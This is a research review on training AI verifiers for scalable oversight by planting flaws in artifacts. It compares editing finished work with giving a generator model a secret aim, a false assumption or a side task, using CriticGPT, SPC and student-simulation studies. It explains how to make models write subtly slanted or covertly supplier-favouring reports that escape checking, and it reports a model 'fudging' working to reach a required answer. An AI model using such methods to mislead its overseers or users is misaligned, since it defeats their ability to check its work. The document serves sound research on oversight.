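# Planting Flaws by Hidden Instruction Instead of by Editing

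## Background: planting flaws to train a model that finds them

A language model can learn to find errors in written work by practising on work that contains deliberate errors. Someone plants a flaw in a report, a proof, a plan or a code change and keeps a record of it. The model in training looks for the flaw, and the record shows whether it succeeded. Researchers usually plant the flaw by editing a finished piece of work. The alternative is to give the writing model a secret aim, a false assumption or a side task before it writes the piece, so that the flaw runs through the design and may not show in any one line. Both methods serve scalable oversight, the field of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

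### Scalable oversight

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer they rate highly. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, say that this method is fundamentally limited by people's ability to evaluate the output correctly. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of finding every bug in a codebase and every factual error in a long essay, which hardly any reader will do. A model trained on such readers' ratings may learn to write answers that look good but contain errors the readers systematically miss, and the feedback then rewards the model for those errors.

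*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions of the problem. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) define it as using limited human oversight effectively when training a model, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) define it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a job requires. Overseers often lack both the attention that concerns Amodei and the ability that concerns Bowman. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that must work out, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has broken. Grading its answer takes legal training and a great deal of time. The overseer in such cases is usually a person, but *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that the weaker party need not be human. A small model that people trust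 can also judge a large one that they do not.

The shortage of attention has become the more pressing of the two. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) says that plausible research now takes little effort to produce with AI but still takes a lot to check, and that polished prose and tidy figures have become a weaker sign of reliable work. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume alone threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI systems write anything beyond an expert's understanding. They quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts under the pseudonym roon, as saying that staff now have little choice but to let a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first copy produced. If a model has to do this reading, it needs to be trained to read critically.

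Most proposals for scalable oversight include a model that finds flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) lists critique, in which a model points out possible flaws in a proposed solution; debate, in which two models argue before a judge; and prover-verifier games, in which a capable model must write solutions that a less capable one can check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains the appeal with the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted, but if a second AI system picks out a few lines as defective, a person can read those lines and quickly decide whether the complaint is right. This assumes that it is easier to confirm a bug that someone has pointed out than to find one, as *Self-critiquing models for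 assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) states openly. The idea has little record outside the laboratory so far, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses these protocols in production.

### Why plant flaws on purpose

To reward the critical reader for finding the errors in a long contract, the developer must already know where they are, which is the problem the reader is supposed to solve. If the errors arose naturally, the developer has to pay an expert to find them, and the expert may miss some. The training would then penalize the model for correctly pointing out an error that the expert missed.

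A planted flaw is known before anyone looks for it. A reference description records the flaw so that a person or program can mark a critique against it. Saunders and colleagues asked hired writers to produce summaries that were clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to recognize as wrong, and to write down the critique a careful reader should make. The same writers later checked whether other people's critiques covered the intended one. Saunders and colleagues explain that without this record, nobody could tell a valid critique of a poor summary from a misleading critique of a good one.

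In the theory of debate, a dishonest debater can break a claim into many smaller claims, just one of which is false, so that neither side knows which one it is. The honest side can then do no better than guess. Shah and colleagues call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Recording a correct reference description of a planted flaw prevents this situation during training, because at least one party can say exactly what is wrong.

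The record covers only the planted flaw, so the work may also contain natural flaws that nobody has listed. If the planted flaw never made it into the work, the reference description is false.

### One round of the training game

In this report, the artifact is the whole piece of work under review. The perturber is the model or person that produces flawed artifacts, and a perturber that writes the whole artifact is called a generator. The verifier is the model that learns to judge artifacts or point out their flaws.

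1. The developer sets a task, for example a report on whether a town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones.
2. The perturber produces a report with a flaw in it, and the developer files a reference description, such as "the report counts the state subsidy twice". In some rounds the developer supplies a sound report instead.
3. The verifier receives the task and the report, without the reference description. It returns a verdict (sound or flawed) or a written critique.
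4. A program, a person or another model compares this judgement with the record.
5. The verifier earns a reward if its judgement was right. The perturber earns one if the verifier missed a flaw that was really there.

Step 2 needs sound reports because a verifier trained only on flawed artifacts could answer "flawed" every time and always be right. If half of the artifacts are sound, that answer is right only half the time. Asking for a critique is stricter still, because the verifier must then identify the double-counted subsidy, not just say that something is wrong.

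The condition at the end of step 5, that the flaw is actually present, matters just as much. If the perturber were rewarded for every miss regardless, its easiest strategy would be to submit a good report and falsely record a flaw in it. The verifier would be penalized for correctly approving the report, and over many rounds it would learn to object to good work.

Published versions of the game differ in what they reward. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the perturber makes one correct step in a chain of reasoning incorrect. The verifier is a process reward model, which scores reasoning step by step, and it labels the step 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The perturber is rewarded when the verifier labels the corrupted step 1. This contest is meant to make the errors subtler and the verifier better at catching them.

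In *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025), the verifier earns its main reward for judging correctly whether an answer contains errors, and an additional reward if its diagnosis leads to a successful correction. A vague diagnosis such as "something is off in the middle" therefore earns less than one that allows a repair. The perturber, the model that writes the faulty answers, earns its main reward for misleading answers and an additional reward for answers that are hard to diagnose and correct. Developers can also run a simpler version that trains only the verifier and leaves the perturber unchanged.

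### Local and non-local flaws

How much the verifier learns depends on the kind of flaw. A local flaw is in one passage, and a reader can find it by checking that passage carefully enough. A non-local flaw lies in how the parts fit together, in what is missing, or in the approach, so no single passage contains it.

A travel plan with two trains shows the difference. If the plan lists the second departure as 15:40 but the timetable has 14:40, the flaw is local. If every time matches the timetable but the first train arrives ten minutes after the second leaves, each line is correct and the flaw is in the connection between them.

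*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) defines this distinction exactly for short chains of reasoning. It assigns a response y two values. Local soundness, L(y), is 1 if the evidence and the earlier steps support every substantive step, and 0 if any substantive step is unsupported. Global sufficiency is G(y) = A(y) · C(y), where A(y) is 1 if the reasoning pursues what the question asked, and C(y) is 1 if the stated steps establish the answer the model gives. A response falls into the "local-global gap" when L(y) = 1 and G(y) = 0.

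Their example is a question about which of two films, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*, has the director who was born first. The model correctly names both directors, finds the birth years 1960 and 1926, and notes that the director of *Moonstruck* is older, but then answers *Please Give*. A checker that compares each step with the evidence would find no error in the steps. A reader can easily catch this mismatch by comparing the last line with the one before it. A chain of well-supported steps that answers a different question from the one asked is harder to notice, and the same checker would miss it too.

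Longer artifacts leave more room for such failures. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a system of many AI agents for mathematical research, lists ways a proof can fail even though each section looks plausible: one section uses a result under the wrong assumptions, definitions drift between sections, a case is missing, or the conclusion differs from the statement to be proved. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) mentions research answers that stray from the topic, which may not be obvious from any single step. Omissions are another large group, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) explains that they are hard to see because the reader has to notice what is absent, whereas a contradiction or an invented fact is there to point at. The bus report could also be slanted towards one manufacturer through its choice of years, the costs it leaves out and the order of its arguments, even if every figure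 is correct.

The difference matters for training because a verifier learns to do what is rewarded. If each planted flaw is confined to a single passage, the verifier can earn full marks by reading the passages one at a time. It is never rewarded for asking whether the plan solves the right problem, whether a cost is missing or whether the evidence has been picked to suit a conclusion. It may therefore never learn to ask these questions, and would then check the slanted bus report sentence by sentence and approve it. Experiments would have to show whether it might still generalise beyond what its training requires.

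Non-local flaws also make the AI critic's claims harder to check in the contract example. Shah and colleagues assume that the critic can show a person a few relevant lines. If the contract never settles who pays for late delivery, there are no such lines, and the person must search the whole contract or trust the critic. When people can check less of the critic's work, they have to depend more on its training.

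### Two ways to plant a flaw

Edit-based perturbation starts from a finished artifact, the clean original, and changes part of it, as hired programmers did with the code on which OpenAI trained its bug-finding model CriticGPT. In the bus report, an editor might turn an annual fuel saving of 40,000 into 400,000. Comparing the two versions shows where the change is, and the clean original can serve as the matching sound example. Editing works best for local flaws, although it can also create broader ones. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), which concerns the assumptions that let a study claim to have measured cause and effect, distinguishes flaws of commission, where the text describes a bad design choice, from flaws of omission, which an editor can create by deleting the section that supports an assumption. A flaw in the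 basic approach is harder to edit in because the method, figures and conclusion all depend on that approach, and an editor who changes one without the others leaves a visible inconsistency.

A hidden instruction is a secret aim, a false assumption or a side task that the developer gives to the generator and withholds from the verifier. For a report on electric buses, the developer might tell the generator to persuade the town council to buy them whatever the evidence (a secret aim), to assume that passenger numbers will double (a false assumption), or to steer the maintenance contract to a particular firm (a side task). The generator has the instruction while it writes the entire report, so its choice of comparisons, its omissions and its conclusion can all follow from it. This makes the report consistent in a way that a report edited to add a flaw often isn't. The verifier sees only the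 ordinary task and the finished report.

This second method has two disadvantages compared with editing. First, it produces no sound version of the same report, so there is nothing to compare the flawed one with and no ready example of what the verifier should approve. Second, the instruction doesn't guarantee the flaw. The generator may ignore it, follow it so weakly that the report remains sound, or make an unrelated mistake instead. A hidden instruction lands only when the finished artifact has the intended flaw. Training a verifier this way therefore requires a substitute for the clean original and a way to check that the flaw landed.

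## Editing a finished artifact, and what the clean original provides

### CriticGPT: bugs planted by hand

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a programming question with a proposed answer and comments on the errors in the code. McAleese and colleagues started with questions and answers used to train ChatGPT and kept the answers that were at least half Python. They then paid programmers to insert errors into many of these answers, a procedure they called tampering.

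A contractor edited a subtle bug into a model-written answer and wrote an explanation of it, worded as if they had caught it while reviewing someone's code. The contractor then ran a critic model on the altered code and checked that the critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule but report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the research team and the models. They updated the critic twice during the months of collection, so the bugs in much of the data had to escape detection by an early CriticGPT and not just ChatGPT.

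The same contractor next compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. For each critique, the contractor rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether it pointed out the planted bug. This measure, called critique-bug inclusion, covers only the bug that the contractor specified beforehand, so a critique that lists five other real problems but overlooks that one scores low. The contractor also answered questions about missed problems, nitpicks, invented problems and overall quality. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ranking, not critique-bug inclusion, and trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Rating critique-bug inclusion gave the contractors something definite to think about before they ranked the critiques.

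OpenAI could have skipped the tampering and collected ratings of critiques on untouched answers. McAleese and colleagues give four reasons against this:

- Style influences raters, so a critique may win because it reads well.
- Raters may be unable to confirm a critique that makes an obscure claim.
- Raters may not notice an important bug that the critiques leave out.
- Many answers contain no severe bug, and critiques of those answers teach the critic little.

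Planting a bug gives raters a reference description to judge by. The rest of the code stays as the model wrote it, which would not be true of code from an existing bug dataset.

The ratings support this reasoning. Pairs of raters agreed more often about critique-bug inclusion than about the other questions. When they chose the better of two critiques, they often disagreed on low-scoring untouched code, but agreed much more often on code with a planted bug and its description. Critics trained only on untouched code also did far worse, both on planted bugs and on bugs that people had found in ordinary answers. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among raters produced a worse reward model. They did not isolate that cause, and the shortage of severe bugs in untouched code could explain part of the gap. The comparison also used GPT-4 in place of human raters.

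Raters preferred the models' critiques of planted bugs to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time, although the reviewers had spent a median of about fifty minutes on each. For bugs that nobody had planted, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques only 63% of the time.

Editing might leave a trace that reveals a planted bug, such as a variable name that doesn't fit the rest of the code. Such a trace is a style cue, a surface trait that shows how an artifact was made but not that it is wrong. To look for obvious cues, McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators, models that classify code as tampered or not. Small discriminators performed poorly, and larger ones did steadily better. An obvious cue is therefore unlikely, because a small model would probably have picked it up. This result doesn't show whether the larger models understood the bugs or recognised subtler style cues.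 In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, which suggests that they did more than spot tampering.

The study provides little evidence about non-local flaws. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that complex bugs in real software can spread over many lines and may be hard to locate or explain, and that they did not investigate such bugs. The average answer in their training data was under 400 tokens (words or parts of words), which is a few dozen lines of code with no other files around it. The critique format also suits local bugs better, because CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the code, and a missing safeguard may leave nothing to quote.

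OpenAI's later work dealt with this problem by giving the reviewer more to read. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but suited simpler tasks and was not fit for deployment. Their reviewer can search all the files of a software project and run the code. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines often misses how they affect the code that depends on them. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues tested it partly on problems that people had already confirmed, and they point out that such a test cannot show whether a new finding is correct. They do not mention planted bugs, but a test on planted bugs has the same limitation.

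### SPC: an automatic test for an altered step

Tampering by hand takes skilled labour, and the bugs become outdated quickly as critics improve. *SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated the work for mathematics. It starts from two copies of one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct reasoning step as a wrong one. The other, the critic, reads the problem and the solution up to a certain step, and judges whether that last step is correct. The sneaky generator is an editor despite its name, because everything before the altered step comes from another model's correct solution.

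It first learned from PRM800K, a collection of model-written mathematical steps that people had marked correct or incorrect. Chen and colleagues paired correct and incorrect steps that followed the same beginning. GPT-4 then wrote out how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one, using one of five error types: faulty logic, miscalculation, misread conditions, a wrong rule or a wrong approach.

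A model that tries to write a wrong step may still write a correct one, and a single step has no answer key. Chen and colleagues considered AI judges too biased for the job and human labelling too laborious, so they tested each step by what happened after it:

1. A solver model writes a solution that reaches the right answer, and the program picks one step from it.
2. The sneaky generator rewrites that step.
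3. The solver finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one.
4. The program keeps the pair only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step succeed and none of those from the altered step do.

The test needs the original step as well as the altered one. Suppose the solver makes four attempts from each step, on a problem so hard that it succeeds only one time in ten. After a harmless rewrite, all four attempts would still fail with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and anyone who looked only at the altered step would conclude that the rewrite had done damage. But the test also requires at least three successes in four attempts from the original step. That would happen only about 0.4% of the time, so the program would almost always discard the pair. With four attempts on each side, a harmless rewrite can pass the full test at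 most about 2.3% of the time, however hard or easy the problem is.

The test measures whether a step derails a particular solver, which is not quite the same as whether the step is wrong. If the solver repairs a real error, the program throws away a good training example. A correct but confusing step could also derail every attempt, and the program would then label it wrong. Only 21.5% of the first sneaky generator's edits derailed the solver, rising to 33.6% after two rounds of training. When Chen and colleagues stopped using the failed edits as negative examples in the generator's training, the proportion fell to 12.1%.

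The edits that pass the test go to the critic. If the critic spots the error, it gets +1 and the sneaky generator gets −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed. This contest helps only when the two sides are fairly even. After one round of training, the sneaky generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and adding data from those games to the critic's training lowered its ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues then matched the same generator against the older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. With data from those games, the score rose to 77.7%.

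The table shows the average percentage of correct and incorrect steps that the critic judged accurately on three human-labelled mathematics datasets. The last column gives the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size trained on the output of the larger reasoning model R1.

| Test set | SPC before self-play | SPC after two rounds | Distilled R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 70.8 | 77.7 | 75.2 |
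| PRM800K | 71.0 | 75.8 | 71.4 |
| DeltaBench | 54.9 | 60.5 | 50.9 |

The critic's gain on DeltaBench, a set of long solutions by reasoning models, came mainly from raising fewer false alarms, which is not what the training was meant to produce. Its success on correct steps rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, but the proportion of errors it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. On PRM800K, it improved on both correct and incorrect steps.

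Chen and colleagues also let the critic supervise a solver, which had to rewrite any step the critic rejected, up to five times. A larger Qwen model then solved 83.0% of the problems in the MATH500 set, up from 78.0%. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a majority vote over five solutions scored 16.7% without the critic and 23.3% with it, a difference of only two problems out of thirty.

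### A label, a location and a matching control

Both projects depend on a clean original, which provides a label, a location and a control.

The label comes from knowing that somebody made a sound piece of work worse, so strictly it is relative. ChatGPT's answers may already have had bugs, so the contractors knew only that their version had one more. SPC's labels support a stronger claim, because its original steps come from solutions that reached the right answer and usually do so again when the solver repeats the work. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, a program derives the label by comparing the altered step with the one in a reference solution. It checks, for example, whether the two expressions simplify to the same thing and whether they give the same numbers. If they do, the edit has changed only the wording, and the perturber is penalised for failing to plant an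 error.

Knowing where the flaw is makes a critique much easier to grade. A contractor who knows which line they changed can check whether the critique identifies the problem there without understanding the rest of the program. In SPC, the location is fixed in advance because the altered step is always the last one the critic reads.

The clean original is a useful control because it matches the flawed version in topic, difficulty and vocabulary, and nearly matches it in length. A verifier trained on both can't use these traits to identify the flawed one. If the clean bus reports came from one consultancy and the flawed ones from another, the verifier could score well by recognising each consultancy's house style. Editing removes that shortcut everywhere except in the edited passage, where the editor's own habits may still show, which is why OpenAI needed its discriminators.

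### Why a flawed plan is hard to edit in

An edited artifact keeps the plan of the original. Whoever wrote the bus report chose the question, the options and how to compare them, and someone who changes a few figures leaves those choices in place.

Automatic checks can tighten this limit. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, an altered step must be between half and twice as long as the original, and its edit distance from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, may not exceed 0.35. These rules keep the altered step a plausible variant of the correct one. They also rule out a change of approach, which keeps the comparison meaningful and the label reliable, because a step that took a different but valid route would differ from the original without being wrong.

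An error confined to one step can still be conceptual. One problem from the same work asks for the probability of rolling a 2 on a die whose faces change after the first roll. The chance is 2/6 if the first roll was odd, which happens one time in three, and 1/6 if it was even. Weighting the two cases gives the correct answer, 2/9. Late in training, the perturber wrote a step that averaged them without weighting and got 1/4. The step applies the wrong method with correct arithmetic, and a reader can find the whole mistake there.

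SPC includes "wrong approach" among its error types. It avoids inconsistency by cutting the solution off at the altered step, so no later steps remain to contradict it. A finished report still has its later sections, and they follow from the original plan.

With more work, an editor can plant a flaw that spans a long document. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, to plant errors in machine-learning papers. Each error had to undermine one of the paper's main claims, and the model could change several passages to keep the text coherent. Human checkers examined 59 errors from each model, accepted 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's as valid scientific errors, and found no surface inconsistencies.

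This took more checking than a local edit, and the flaw's location could no longer be known from the edit alone. If a model changes the description of what an algorithm is meant to optimise, the paper's unedited statement about the algorithm's complexity may become wrong too. Xi and colleagues therefore had a fresh copy of the model search each paper for every passage that the error affected, so the record of where the flaw lies depends partly on a model's judgement. They also discarded errors that were too easy or that they could not insert reliably, which left 39% of Gemini's errors and only 7% of GPT-5's.

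To plant a false premise, an editor has to change every passage that depends on it. Suppose an editor wants a sound bus report to assume that passenger numbers will double. The editor has to change the forecast of fare income, the number of buses, the size of the depot, the wage bill, the charging equipment and the recommendation. If twenty passages depend on the assumption and the editor revises each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all twenty right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Otherwise, some leftover figure contradicts the rest of the report, and the verifier can earn its reward by finding that contradiction without checking whether passenger numbers will really double.

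Each further edit also makes the original less useful, because the flaw spreads across more of the report and the original, which serves as the control, matches the flawed version in fewer places. An editor who revised every passage that depends on the assumption would have to rewrite much of the report. It would be easier to give the writer the assumption at the start.

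## Giving the generator a secret aim, a false assumption or a side task

With a hidden instruction, the developer changes the writer's brief and leaves the writing to the writer. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose an ordinary task and gather the data it needs.
2. Write the hidden instruction, together with a reference description of the flaw it should cause.
3. Give the generator the task and the instruction, and let it produce everything: the analysis, the tables, the text and the summary.
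4. Remove the instruction and anything that repeats it, such as the generator's working notes or a remark that it left some pupils out "as requested".
5. Pass only the artifact to the verifier, with the ordinary task.

Suppose the task is to report whether a reading programme raised test scores. A hundred pupils joined. Sixty finished and gained 8 points on average, and the forty who left early gained 0. A comparison group that never joined gained 5 points over the same period. The generator works from the pupils' records.

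The artifact must still contain enough information to expose the flaw. If the report never mentions that a hundred pupils joined, a verifier that can't see the records can't discover that forty are missing, and training would reward it for guessing. The developer can prevent this by requiring enrolment figures, or the data in an appendix, as part of the ordinary task.

### A false assumption: pupils who leave don't count

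A sound report counts everyone who joined. The average gain is then (60 × 8 + 40 × 0) / 100 = 4.8 points, slightly below the comparison group's 5, so there is no sign that the programme helped. Now the developer tells the generator to assume that pupils who leave a programme don't count towards its results.

| | Everyone who joined | Leavers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils counted | 100 | 60 |
| Average gain | 4.8 | 8.0 |
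| Comparison group's gain | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Difference | −0.2 | +3.0 |

The assumption reverses the conclusion, and it is false because pupils who stay to the end probably differ from those who leave, for example in how settled they are or how much help they get at home. The comparison group contains both kinds. If 60% of that group would have finished the programme, and they gained 8 points without it while the rest gained 0.5, the group's average would be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 5, exactly as observed. The programme would then have added nothing to the finishers' gain. Statisticians guard against this error by counting everyone who joined, including those who left, which they call intention-to-treat analysis.

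A false assumption tends to produce a single flaw in method that affects the rest of the report. In the reading report, the methods section defines the sample as sixty pupils, every table starts from sixty, and the summary reports a 3-point advantage and recommends more funding. The arithmetic is correct and the sections are consistent, so the reader has to ask who is missing from the sample to find the flaw. It shows in the definition of the sample, or in the gap between sixty and a hundred if the report gives the enrolment figure.

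A one-line edit to the sound report could change 4.8 to 8 in the summary, but the table would still give 4.8 for a hundred pupils, and the mismatch would reveal the edit. An edit works better when a script computes the figures, because one added line that filters out the leavers would change every table when the script is rerun. But the prose would still explain why the programme made no difference, next to a table that shows it ahead by 3 points.

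### How well models keep to a false assumption

The generator has to keep to the false assumption throughout the document. The most direct measurements of whether models can do this come from education research. Developers of tutoring software and teacher training want simulated pupils who make the same mistake consistently, which requires a model that will reason from a false belief.

A model told to reason from a false belief often doesn't give the answer that belief implies. In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) wrote 101 documented misconceptions as small programs that compute the wrong answer a student with each misconception would give. One is the belief that the square root of a sum equals the sum of the square roots, so that √(3² + 4) becomes 3 + 2 = 5 instead of about 3.61. They described a misconception to each of nine open models and asked it to solve a problem accordingly.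 On average the models gave the predicted wrong answer 32.3% of the time, and the best did so 53.9% of the time. The difficulty of the problems probably explains some of the failures, because the same models got only 65.7% of the problems right when they tried to.

On average, an example worked better than a description. After seeing one of a student's mistakes, including the steps, the models predicted that student's answer to a differently framed problem 46.5% of the time. It may therefore help to show the generator another report that omits the people who left, as well as stating the rule.

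More capable models are not reliably better at continuing with an error. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a simulated student's faulty working, removed the final answer, and told models to continue without correcting anything. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer in 21.6% of cases and the correct answer in 70.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer in 40.0% of cases, and gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller open model, did so in about half. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised this rate to 51.8% for Sonnet but only to 25.7% for Opus. The models had to infer the error from the working, so they might have kept to a plainly stated assumption more often.

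Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this problem the competence paradox. As *StudentSim* (2026) summarises it, a capable model playing a learner with partial knowledge writes fluent but unreliable student work, because its habits of reasoning and helpfulness override the description of what the learner knows. Yuan and colleagues argue from earlier literature and ran no experiments, but the results for Opus fit their account.

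The flaw can also disappear when the model revises its answer. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) had seven models play a student who had given a wrong answer, then gave them a teacher's feedback that addressed the student's actual misconception, addressed a different one, or said only that the answer was wrong. A convincing student would change to the right answer mainly in the first case. They measure this with a Selective Flip Score, F_T − ½(F_M + F_G), where each F is the proportion of answers that become correct after targeted, misaligned or generic feedback. For GPT-OSS-120B on one set of arithmetic problems, the three proportions were 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, which gives a score close to zero. The model had evidently solved the problem again from scratch, whatever the feedback said.

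Do and colleagues never told the models which misconception they were supposed to have, so their result is weak evidence about a generator that knows its false assumption. It is still a reason to be careful with generators that check their own drafts, because a model that reviews its reading report and notices the forty missing pupils may put them back.

A generator can also follow the instruction in a way that defeats the purpose. When Ikram and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for student working that ended in a particular wrong answer, it sometimes solved the problem correctly and then forced the wrong answer. In a problem about a packet of plastic spoons, it correctly found that the packet held 10, then subtracted 6 for no good reason to get the required 4. Ikram and colleagues call this "correct-then-fudge". A judge model gave 23.8% of 26,584 pieces of working its lowest realism score,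 which it used mainly for this fault and for broken arithmetic.

In the reading report, the same behaviour would produce sound tables with a gain of 4.8 and a summary with a gain of 8. The developer would have generated a whole new report to get the equivalent of a one-line edit. The obvious precaution is to give the generator a premise ("leavers don't count") and let the result follow, because a generator told to reach a set result ("report a gain of 8") is more likely to fudge it. Ikram and colleagues did not compare the two, and their prompt already asked for a single mistake that ran through the working from the first sentence, so a premise may not prevent the problem entirely.

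Training makes a model apply a false belief more consistently than prompting does. In *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 3.1 8B to solve simple equations with at least 90% accuracy, then trained it on worked examples of one misconception at a time. One misconception was adding the number outside a bracket instead of multiplying by it, so that 3(x + 2) becomes 3 + (x + 2). After 800 examples, the model made this mistake on 89.7% of the problems where it could arise.

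The model also began to fail on problems unrelated to the misconception, and its overall accuracy fell to 23.2%. Mixing in just 100 correct examples brought the accuracy back to 87.4% while the misconception remained. A few misconceptions barely took hold, such as the belief that 2(3 × 4) equals 2 × 3 × 2 × 4, which appeared in only 9.4% of the relevant answers after 3,200 examples.

The loss of accuracy on other problems matters because a generator trained this way would also make errors that the reference description doesn't cover. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, found the same loss in three models. But when they trained the models on ten misconceptions together, overall accuracy stayed above 90% without added correct examples. They suspect that the contrast between different errors helps a model tell right from wrong. The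 training needed at least 100 examples of each misconception, because with 80 the models reliably learned only one of the ten.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on wrong final answers without the working, and these models reproduced the misconception less than 30% of the time, however many examples they saw. By analogy, a developer who wants a generator to omit leavers should train it on whole reports that omit them, because wrong conclusions alone don't show where the error enters.

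In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) built training data by checking invented misconceptions and wrong answers against each other. Training on this data likewise made models better at giving the wrong answer a stated misconception leads to.

All of this evidence comes from school mathematics, mostly from solutions a few lines long. A report is much longer, so the generator has more opportunities to lapse. On the other hand, a misconception about square roots contradicts something a model reliably gets right, while leaving out people who quit is a mistake that human analysts make too. The generator may follow that kind of assumption more readily. It may also accept an invented fact it cannot check, such as that the forty leavers moved away before the programme began. Such a fact would be a useful false assumption only if the verifier's material contradicted it.

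### A secret aim: make the programme look good

A secret aim specifies what the generator should achieve but not how. If the developer asks it to make the reading programme look good, it might leave out the pupils who left, open with whichever age group gained most, or replace the comparison group with last year's weaker intake. It could also state truthfully in the summary that pupils who completed the programme gained 8 points, and put the 4.8 in an appendix.

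The result is usually a slant, built up from many small choices that all lean the same way. A reader can find it only by asking what else the writer could have chosen and what the report would then have concluded.

The slant may be in the facts or just in the tone. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), which examines how language models report statistical results, counts changed factual claims separately from changes in tone alone. In the reading report, saying that the programme's pupils gained 8 points on average changes a fact, because the average for all pupils in it is 4.8. Calling 4.8 "an encouraging gain" changes only the tone. The developer has to decide beforehand whether tone alone counts as a flaw, or the verifier will be trained inconsistently on similar reports.

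The closest evidence on how a slant develops comes from two studies of AI data analysts. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), models with opposing personas, such as a believer and a sceptic, analysed the same data over ten rounds. Their results were nearly identical in the first round but steadily diverged as they tried different analyses. Each model then reported an analysis that suited its persona better than the average of those it was trying by the tenth round. The bias therefore came from both the analyses a model tried and the one it chose to report. The comparison of reported effects included only runs that had passed a review for major methodological errors, so a reviewer looking for such errors would have accepted these analyses.

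*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also found that personas changed how often models judged a hypothesis to be supported. The differences shrank but did not disappear when runs that failed a compliance check were discarded.

A persona gives the generator an attitude. An order to mislead the reader might have a stronger effect, or the generator might refuse it. If the drift between rounds also happens with secret aims, a generator with time for only one analysis may write a fairly honest report, and the developer would have to let it try several analyses to get a misleading one.

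A secret aim is productive because the generator is free to choose how to slant the report, but this freedom also makes the reference description hard to write. "The report favours the programme" is true of every successful attempt, but it is too vague for marking a critique. The developer can complete the description only once the report is finished and it is clear which choices produced the slant.

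A one-line edit can give a report a slanted tone by changing "no clear effect" to "promising results". It can also remove an inconvenient sentence, such as the one that mentions the forty people who left. But it can't reproduce a series of choices that are each defensible but together mislead, because the original writer wrote the report without a secret aim.

### A side task: favour a named supplier

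A side task adds a second goal to the assigned one. The developer might ask for a proper evaluation of the reading programme that also steers the school towards Supplier A's reading materials. The answer to the main question can still be entirely correct, with a gain of 4.8 points against 5 and no sign of a benefit. But the report might then blame the result on poor books and recommend Supplier A's. An appendix might compare three suppliers on licence price, where Supplier A is cheapest, and omit the cost of training teachers, where it is most expensive.

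The flaw usually lies outside the report's main finding, in the recommendations, the background or the choice of comparisons. A verifier that checks only whether the programme raised scores would approve the report. The reference description therefore has to identify the unsupported step, for instance by stating that nothing in the data connects the result with the quality of the books.

Research on advertising in chatbots uses side tasks of the same kind. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025) describes prompting a model to answer the user's question while unobtrusively mentioning a product and its qualities. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) studies advertisements that a model blends into answers based on retrieved documents. It uses four advertising styles to test whether detectors still work when advertisers change their approach. If every side task in a verifier's training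 took the form of a friendly recommendation, the verifier could have trouble detecting side tasks that take other forms.

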